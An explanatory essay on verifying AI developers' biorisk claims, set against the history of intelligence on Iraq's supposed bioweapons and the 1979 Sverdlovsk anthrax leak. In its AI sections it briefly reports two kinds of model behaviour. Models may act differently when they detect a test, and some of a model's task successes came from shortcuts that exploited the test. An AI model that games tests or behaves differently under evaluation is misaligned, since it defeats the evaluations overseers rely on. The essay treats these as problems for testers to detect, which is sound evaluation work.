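# Checking AI developers' biological-risk claims, compared with checking secret intelligence on hidden weapons programs

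## What it takes to check a claim about biological risk

A biorisk claim is a statement about how much an artificial-intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude make these claims when they release new models. They usually do so in a model report, also called a system card, which describes the company's tests and conclusions. A key conclusion is whether the model has reached a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model. The developer may report that the model is below the threshold, that it has crossed it, or that the tests were inconclusive.

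Release decisions depend partly on developers' claims about biological risk, and outsiders often have little other evidence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies. Apart from the publicly described question sets, they found so little detail that they could do little more than take the companies' word. They also noted that companies have an incentive not to find dangers in their own models, because doing so obliges them to do extra safety work.

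Governments face an older version of this problem when an intelligence agency says that another state is hiding a biological weapons program. The evidence is secret, and people outside the agency have to decide whether to believe the claim. In both cases, it matters whether anyone can carry out a re-test. A re-test is a check by someone other than the claimant, on the same object or an equivalent one, that could show the claim to be wrong.

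### Four claims that sound alike

Calling a model dangerous in biology can mean at least four things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The narrowest claim is that the model answers biology questions well. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, tests this directly, but readers also need to know which version of the model the company tested and how human experts scored on the same questions. Ho and Berg treat a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score ambiguous because benchmark questions leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

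A stronger claim is that the model helps people do laboratory work. Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. This takes human participants and a comparison group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), although the people with models tended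 to get further through the intermediate steps. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed, but only the second bears on what people can do in a laboratory.

Another claim is that a model raises the chance of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from a person's intention through design and production to release. A model that eases one step may leave the overall odds almost unchanged if another step, such as getting into a well-equipped laboratory, still stops most people. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of tools people already have. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with the later steps. Their conclusion that the models of the time posed no immediate risk is now dated, but their argument about the chain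 still holds. To support a claim about attacks, someone would have to combine uplift figures with estimates of how many people want to do such harm and what materials they can get. Testing a model does not provide those estimates.

A developer may also say that someone is already misusing its model. Checking this claim requires records of conversations, account details and some basis for judging intent, since a legitimate researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer holds nearly all of that evidence.

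### Five conditions for a re-test

Five conditions determine how good a re-test can be: access to the same object, access to the same test, freedom to test hard, a threshold stated in advance, and freedom to publish.

The object being checked is the model's weights, the numbers a developer sets through training, which determine what the model produces. If the weights are closed, the developer keeps them private and outsiders can use the model only through the company's service. If they are open, the developer publishes them, and anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. Testers of a closed model depend on the company to keep the same version available. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe keeping the same version available as important for independent replication. They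 also warn that a developer may keep changing a model while outsiders test it before release, so that the public gets a different version from the one tested.

To repeat a developer's test, outsiders need the same questions, prompts, scoring rules and human comparison, and they seldom get all of these. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reviewed three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that none included an example question from the chemical and biological benchmarks or fully described how the testers had elicited answers from the model.

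Some of this secrecy has a sound reason. A test question can be an infohazard, true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. Ho and Berg doubt that infohazards are the whole explanation, because the reports also omit harmless details such as the range of possible scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied, suggests that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. Readers then have a second organisation's word as well as the developer's, which is better than the developer's word alone but not as good as a re-test.

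Freedom to test hard matters because a casual test can miss what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what a more skilled or persistent effort could get. Clumsy prompts, missing tools, too little computing time and safeguards that make the model refuse all widen the gap. Testers can avoid the refusals by using a safeguards-off version, a copy whose refusals or blocking filters the developer has removed or reduced. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups working on biosafety have tested its models both with and without such safeguards.

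Time is scarcer. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires signatories to use testing methods that match the abilities of potential misusers. A week leaves little time for such testing. Researchers who test without an invitation have even less support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged their work.

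Stating a threshold in advance keeps both sides from deciding what a result means after they have seen it. Medical researchers do this through preregistration, writing down their question and method before they collect data. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial with completion of the core sequence as the primary outcome, and found no significant difference between participants with models and those without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without. If the team had been free to choose its main result afterwards, it could have chosen that one.

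McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what would falsify the report's conclusion. Reed and colleagues found no concrete falsification condition in any of the three reports. This omission is the hardest to excuse, because naming the score that would change the company's mind takes little effort and would rarely reveal anything hazardous.

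Others may not hear about a re-test that went badly unless the testers are free to publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, testers must submit publications for the company's written approval, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research have both published after such reviews, but the approval requirement still lets a company block a report on a test of its own claim.

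Public bodies favor openness, with exceptions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for other evaluators to replicate the work where feasible. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of that piece describes the exception as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold sensitive material, such as chemical and biological test data, to avoid misuse and contamination.

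### Repeating a test, or testing the claim another way

An outsider with good access still has to choose how to check the claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two functions in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that both tend to be called "verification". In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work, either by re-running its tests with the same prompts and scoring or by reviewing its methods and reasoning. In robustness assessment, they test the claim using methods they choose themselves.

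Re-running a test can expose a coding error, a biased scoring rule or a result that depends on the wording of one prompt, but not that the test measured the wrong thing. If the questions measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, an exact repetition will give the same misleading score. A reviewer who examines the test's design may notice this flaw, and so may a team that tests the claim with a different method. That team does not need the developer's questions, but it needs skilled people, time and a version of the model that will not refuse its own questions. If its results disagree with the developer's, the disagreement is harder to interpret than one from a re-run, because the two teams may have measured different things or the outside team may have been worse at testing.

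### A file and a hidden program

AI testers have one large advantage over weapons inspectors because a model is a file. Whoever holds it can copy it, run it again next year under the same conditions, and give it to a rival team that doubts the first result. Inspectors cannot copy a hidden weapons program, which consists of people, buildings and materials and changes while they look for it. Its managers can move equipment, destroy records and prepare for a visit.

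In practice the advantage is smaller than it sounds. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, lists several complications. A model's outputs vary from run to run even when testers set its random sampling to zero. Different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A model may also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. This last problem, test awareness, makes an AI evaluation a little more like an announced inspection.

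A more basic limit is that the harm depends on things outside the file, namely who uses the model, what they already know and what equipment they can reach. Nobody can copy those things. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues resembles an inspection more than a benchmark, because it took 39 four-hour sessions and anyone who repeated it would need new participants, who might by then be more practised with AI. Having the file helps most in checking question scores, less in checking laboratory trials, and very little in checking estimates of the chance of an attack.

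### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a check detects a real capability 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability exists. A positive result would prove that it exists, but after a negative result the observer should still think there is about a 29% chance that it does.

Take 100 such cases. In 50 of them the capability is real, and the check catches 30 and misses 20. In the other 50 there is nothing to find, and the check finds nothing. That makes 70 negative results, and behind 20 of them sits a real capability. Written as Bayes' rule, the probability that the capability exists after a negative result is

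(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

So the observer's belief should fall from 50% to about 29%, not to zero. The same calculation applies to the inspectors who searched Iraq before the 2003 war and to a team testing a language model. Someone who started at 90% would still be at 78% after the same negative result, while someone who started at 10% would drop to about 4%. Two people can therefore accept the same finding and still disagree without either making a mistake.

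The 60% is invented for the example, and real testers seldom know their own figure. The Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers about safety arguments that treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A failed search is still some evidence of absence, but how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If harder testing raised the detection rate from 60% to 90%, a negative result would bring the 50% belief down to about 9%. This is why the elicitation gap matters so much for claims of safety. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises testers to report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising as they spend more effort.

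A second check can also help if it is able to catch what the first one missed. If an independent check with the same 60% detection rate also came back negative, the belief would fall from 29% to about 14%. Repeating the same test, with the same blind spot, would leave it near 29% no matter how many times the testers ran it. This is a strong reason to check a safety claim with a new method rather than repeat the old one.

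Positive results also deserve some suspicion, because real tests give false alarms. OpenAI describes a case in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from shortcuts that exploited the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a positive result in the worked example would raise the belief from 50% to 86%.

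The arithmetic is compatible with Ho and Berg's view that low benchmark scores are reassuring and high ones are ambiguous. They were asking what scores on test questions imply about weapons, and a high score leaves every later step of the chain open. The arithmetic is about whether the test detected the capability it was meant to measure, which has to be settled first. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried hard to raise it.

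## Iraq, 2002 to 2004: weapons intelligence tested by inspectors

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress and President George W. Bush that Iraq had biological weapons and was running a program to make more. Bush repeated the claim in speeches, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. They found neither the weapons nor the program.

Outsiders can trace this claim from its source to its refutation because Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, and gave it access to every document the agencies had used. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) records who could examine each piece of evidence before the war and what they concluded from it.

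### The October 2002 estimate

The U.S. Intelligence Community stated the claim officially in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, senators asked for it in September, during the debate about going to war. The agencies had never before written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programs.

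US intelligence agencies judged that every key part of Iraq's biological program was active, and that most parts were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also judged that Iraq had mobile factories that could probably make, within three to six months, as much biological agent as the country had produced in all the years before that war.

The agencies, which in the late 1990s had thought only that Iraq could have biological weapons, now stated with high confidence that it did. They had some reason for suspicion. Before the Gulf War they had put Iraq's production at up to 1,000 litres of agent, but in 1995, after years of denial, Iraqi officials admitted to about 30,000 litres. Analysts were anxious not to underestimate Iraq again.

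The public could examine very little of this intelligence. The CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), but its first judgment omitted the words "We judge", which opened the secret version, so an inference read like a fact. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects government records, requested the full estimate. In 2004 the CIA sent it 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text.

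### Curveball

The evidence for the mobile factories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer. He flew to Munich in November 1999, applied for asylum, and told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had helped build trucks for producing germs. The Americans codenamed him Curveball. The BND questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 and passed its summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports.

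The BND would not let American officers question him, saying that he disliked Americans and spoke no English. The CIA's analysts therefore worked from material that had been translated and summarized more than once. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005), which drew on interviews with five senior BND officials, describes the process. German officers usually questioned him in Arabic through a translator and wrote summaries in German. DIA staff translated these into English and summarized them again. CIA artists then made detailed drawings from his rough sketches.

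One American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 the BND allowed a doctor attached to the CIA to take a blood sample, which might have shown whether Curveball had been exposed to a germ agent in an accident he had described. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a severe hangover.

Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking who Curveball was. DIA officers told the Commission that their service was only a conduit and that validating the source was the analysts' job. Analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not find out whether he had worked where he claimed. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited in his favor the fact that American contractors had reproduced his design and that it worked. Even a perfect replica would have shown only that such a truck was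 possible, not that Iraq had one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* relays questions from the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg about what the replication involved.

Warnings about Curveball came well before the war. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out a problem with his account of Djerf al-Naddaf, the site near Baghdad where he said he had worked on the trucks. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. American analysts discounted this, suggesting the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of his reporting. That autumn a BND officer told Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's spying in Europe, that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might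 be inventing his story. The officer added that the BND would deny this if anyone asked officially.

The CIA's two camps debated Curveball's reliability at a meeting on 19 December 2002. An officer from Drumheller's division objected that nobody had vetted Curveball and that he could have taken some of his details from public sources. A weapons analyst answered that Curveball's account was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. The official who called the meeting relied on the analyst and played down the objections in his written summary.

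The confirmation was much weaker than it appeared. Three other people had each supplied a single report of mobile facilities. The CIA had judged one of them a fabricator, and the DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002, but the DIA never withdrew his report and the agencies used it in the estimate. Another took back his story in October 2003. Each side also assumed that the other had more evidence. BND officials said that American colleagues kept telling them there were three or four sources, while Drumheller did not at first think the German warning was important because he assumed that the case had other support.

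Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. He could question CIA officials but not Curveball, and the Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told him about the doubts. George Tenet, the CIA's director, and his deputy John McLaughlin said nobody had warned them that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller said he had told both men about problems with Curveball.

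Powell told the Council that an eyewitness had been present at an accident that killed 12 technicians. The BND officials later said that Curveball had only reported rumors of an accident. The Commission wrote that he claimed to have been there, but it had interviewed neither him nor his German handlers. After two long investigations, it was still unclear what he had originally said or whether it was true.

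### The aluminium tubes

The estimate's nuclear claim relied on evidence about high-strength aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were casings for 81-millimetre rockets.

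In this case, the CIA and the Energy Department could test the same tubes. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from tubes of this width could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make material for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. CIA contractors spun the tubes to test their strength. Their initial results, in January 2003, suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA disputed the method, the contractors issued a correction, and the Energy Department rejected the correction.

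The most telling evidence, which required no laboratory, was that the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who told the CIA that rockets were a highly unlikely use, did not know them. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

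The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the estimate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, also thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Rival experts could give specific reasons for disagreeing because they had access to the tubes, which was much harder with Curveball's claims. Their reasons did not persuade the majority. Every agency accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and most took this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way.

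Despite its dissent, the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, partly because of reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. When the IAEA received copies of the documents, it recognized the forgery immediately. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had obtained the documents in October 2002, but the CIA did not properly examine them until after Bush had told Congress, in January 2003, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. They were the easiest evidence to check, because anyone could copy them and give them to a skeptic.

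### What the UN inspectors could do

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, handled biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. Its teams could arrive without notice, take samples, search underground with radar and request private interviews. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reported more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, and no convincing evidence that the Iraqis had known in advance where the teams were going. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* reports 750 inspections at 550 sites by mid-March, including those by the IAEA.

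Interviews were the inspectors' weakest tool. The inspectors asked 38 people to speak privately, but only 10 agreed to the UN's terms. Blix doubted that any witness inside Iraq could be free of government pressure.

Foreign intelligence agencies also supplied tips. One led inspectors to a private house containing documents about uranium enrichment, but others led to places with nothing prohibited, or with ordinary munitions. Blix also tested one of Powell's examples. American analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as chemical decontamination vehicles, and Powell had cited them as a sign that Iraq was cleaning up before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two satellite images had been taken weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

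Three days after Powell's speech, a UN team went to Djerf al-Naddaf. The warehouse Curveball had described was locked, so a microbiologist, Rocco Casagrande, crawled in through an opening in the wall. He took samples from the building and from a discarded basin outside, tested them that afternoon and found no trace of germ agents. The team saw no doors where Curveball had said trucks drove in and out, and a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of the building. A biological team inspected a state seed company at the site on 28 February, according to the IAEA (2003).

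On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that inspectors searching for mobile weapons factories had found food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). He estimated that resolving the remaining disarmament questions would take months. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

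### Why finding nothing did not settle it

The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that the first visit to Djerf al-Naddaf was enough to prove that Curveball had lied. The samples alone could not prove that, because clean surfaces in 2003 are weak evidence of what someone did there in 1997 or 1998. The wall was better evidence because it contradicted a specific part of his story and appeared in satellite images from 1997, when he claimed to have been working at the site.

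The wider claim, that Iraq had a biological program somewhere, was much harder to test. Inspectors had to search a large country for a program that could be carried on trucks. Iraq had also concealed its earlier program from UN inspectors for four years. Its officials now said they had destroyed the old weapons in 1991, but they could not produce enough records to prove it. Blix would not treat missing records as proof of hidden weapons, but he would not rule the weapons out either. The UN resolutions required Iraq to account for them.

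These were good reasons to give the empty searches limited weight. Some CIA staff went further and treated the empty searches as support for the claim. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, they wrote that years of fruitless UN searches for the mobile factories "indicate they are well hidden". This reasoning was wrong, because an empty search can only weaken the case for a hidden program or leave it unchanged. An analyst who thought the inspectors had no chance of finding the factories could have said so before the searches began. The Commission found that the argument about the tubes had become just as hard to disprove, because analysts dismissed Iraq's correct explanation as a cover story.

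### After the invasion

Once the United States occupied Iraq, it could search in ways that UNMOVIC could not. In June 2003 the CIA created the Iraq Survey Group, whose members could enter government offices, read personnel files and question officials who no longer answered to Saddam Hussein. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who reported to the director of central intelligence, published the group's findings in September 2004.

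According to the Commission's summary, the group found that Iraq had apparently destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that its hopes of large-scale production had effectively ended in 1996, when UN inspectors supervised the destruction of its main factory. The group found no evidence of mobile factories and no direct evidence of military biological work after 1996. But it concluded that Iraq's intelligence service had continued some small-scale work, and that the country still had trained scientists and equipment it could have adapted. It thought rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though it noted some facts this didn't fully explain, such as Iraq's acceptance of lower-quality tubes for the same rockets.

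Having the evidence did not prevent new mistakes. In spring 2003 troops found two trailers that the CIA and the DIA quickly declared biological weapons factories, dismissing the Iraqi explanation that they produced hydrogen. Bush announced that the weapons had been found. But other specialists could now inspect the trailers, and in a later DIA review only one of 15 analysts still supported the original conclusion. The Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

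Curveball's story collapsed in the same period. Investigators in Baghdad found that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the truck program began. Travel records showed he was abroad when the supposed accident happened in 1998. The CIA analyst who led the investigation had been one of Curveball's strongest supporters. Superiors accused the analyst of causing trouble by reporting that the story was false. In March 2004 the BND finally allowed a CIA officer to question Curveball, who could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May, 14 months after the invasion.

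The Commission told Bush in a letter, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all of" their pre-war judgments. It blamed them for turning a suspicion into a presumption, so that they demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq in the first place, given its history, and it found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The German officials put more of the blame on political leaders. They told the *Los Angeles Times* that Bush had spoken of at least seven mobile factories, although Curveball claimed to have visited only one of the sites.

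A search thorough enough to settle whether Iraq had a hidden program required control of the country. The United States gained that control only by going to war, too late for the search to inform the decision to invade. Testing Curveball's account would have required much less. Investigators could not get the personnel file before the invasion, but they could get the satellite images, and they needed only German consent to interview him properly. Discrediting him would have removed most of the case that Iraq had a biological weapons program. The official who called the December meeting told the Commission that, without Curveball, the agencies had one other human source "but not much more".

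### The case for protecting sources

The BND had serious reasons to keep Curveball away from outsiders. Drumheller's division warned before Powell's speech that the family he had left in Iraq would be killed if his identity came out, and the BND moved him twice because it feared for his life. People are also less likely to inform on a violent government if they expect their names to be passed on. A former CIA officer conceded that the CIA would never have let the Germans meet one of its informants. Blix, whose inspectors wanted more intelligence, accepted that agencies had to protect their sources and methods.

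This justifies hiding the man's identity, but not hiding how much of the case depended on him. The agencies could have told Congress and Powell that nearly all the evidence for mobile factories came from one informant whom American officers had never been allowed to question. Instead they attributed it to multiple sources and called Curveball credible, by which they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. Some of the secrecy protected the BND's reputation. Its officer told Drumheller that the service would publicly deny its doubts to avoid embarrassment.

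The Commission thought that CIA leaders should have pressed harder to interview Curveball, even if it damaged relations with the Germans. The CIA officer who met him in March 2004 took about a week to conclude that Curveball was lying. An interview need not have revealed his identity, since he was still living in Germany under an assumed name more than a year after that meeting.

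## The Soviet Union: the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths and "yellow rain"

Two decades before the Iraq war, the United States made two other accusations about biological weapons. It said that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from a military facility, and that Soviet allies were attacking villages in Southeast Asia with a poison called "yellow rain". Scientists outside government eventually obtained physical evidence in both cases, which confirmed the core of the first accusation and discredited the second. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson investigated both accusations and at first doubted them.

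### Two explanations for the deaths in Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in spores, the bacterium's dormant form. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. An émigré newspaper in Frankfurt first reported the outbreak that autumn, and early in 1980 it reported an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government said people had eaten meat from infected animals, and that the meat had been sold in breach of veterinary rules.

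The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both countries had joined, bans the production of germ weapons but allows work on vaccines and other defenses, so a leak would break the treaty only if the facility was making weapons. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) inferred from the number of victims that the facility had held more anthrax than peaceful work could require. It concluded that there was a "high probability" that a weapons program was still active there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but thought the evidence was too weak to show that production was continuing.

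The public could not see the evidence for this. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, lists satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, intercepted communications, and mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors.

### Why the tainted-meat story seemed plausible

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson to review the secret evidence. People had gone on dying for nearly two months, longer than analysts thought inhaled anthrax could take to cause symptoms. They therefore supposed that airborne spores had killed the early victims and that contaminated meat had killed the later ones. But Meselson doubted the analysts' sources, which described no intestinal cases. An American scientist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 had also noticed nothing unusual.

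In 1986 Moscow let Meselson question four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their account. They reported 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and 64 deaths. They blamed a batch of bone meal, an animal feed, from a plant that had not kept proper records of sterilization. They also showed autopsy photographs of badly damaged intestines.

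Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and in 1927 an outbreak that doctors blamed on sausage had killed 27 people in another Russian city. He wanted more evidence, including a review of the tissue and interviews with survivors, which he thought could remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

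The victims did have intestinal damage, but it did not show how they had caught the disease. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reports bleeding lesions in the digestive tract in 39 of 42 autopsies. The infection had spread there through the blood. The lymph nodes that drain the intestines were inflamed in only nine cases. The characteristic signs of inhaled anthrax were in the chest, between the lungs. Local pathologists had kept tissue that showed these signs, but the Americans who attended the 1988 meetings did not have it.

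Government analysts noticed a problem in the Soviet figures. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum for the CIA's deputy director, conceded that the Soviet account was "plausible". But two-thirds of the victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Because families share meat, Einsel thought the pattern better fit an accident that hit people at work. The Soviet doctors said that families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest labor and that children ate inspected meat at school. These added assumptions could explain the figures, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could check them.

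### Where the victims were on 2 April

Access improved only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak, and in May he said publicly that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted this. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. Russia's decision to let Meselson's team visit in June 1992 and August 1993 was more useful to outsiders. Russia had also compiled a list of the dead so that it could compensate their families.

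Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) published their results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team started from the compensation list of 68 names and checked it against gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, mainly to learn where each patient had been before falling ill. This gave them usable data on 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived.

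The investigators knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked. They mapped where each person had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 60 of the 66 locations fell in a narrow strip running about 4 km south from Compound 19, the military microbiology facility, to the edge of the city.

A few apparent exceptions were the most informative cases. Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the southern part of the city, but five of them had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32, the base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. One family confirmed the date from a diary. So if the men caught anthrax at the base, it was during the day, on or after 2 April.

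The team then obtained weather records for the city's airport from an archive in Colorado. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip on only one day, 2 April. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. Beyond the city, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 km away.

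At least 18 of the patients worked at the ceramics factory, which the Soviet doctors had said sold infected meat to its staff. The factory was also downwind of Compound 19, so either infected meat or an airborne release could explain those cases. The whole map mattered because infected meat could not easily explain why visiting reservists, factory workers and sheep in distant villages all lay along the path of one day's wind.

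Deaths had continued for weeks after 2 April, which had led American analysts to add contaminated meat to their own account. But old experiments on monkeys showed that spores can survive in the lungs for a long time before causing disease, so inhalation alone could explain the late deaths. A Russian critic objected that a leak should have made far more people ill close to the compound. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud spreads out as it travels, reaching more people at lower doses. They could not explain why no victim was younger than 24. They also could not rule out anthrax in livestock before the leak, since some documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis dated from 5 April.

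The study also counted against parts of the American case. A 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet, which Einsel attached to his memorandum, had described a probable explosion, possibly 1,000 or more cases, and a military takeover of the response. Meselson's team found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical work, and thought the list of 68 might include nearly everyone who died. The toll remains uncertain because of the missing records, but the Soviet doctors had come much closer to it than American intelligence had. American intelligence got much of the detail wrong but was right about the cause, which the doctors had misstated.

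### What the study could not settle

The map showed where the spores came from, but not what Compound 19 was doing with them. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put the release at up to 10 kg, and William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The team's estimates differed by a factor of 150 depending on its assumptions about how easily spores infect people, so the number of victims could not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

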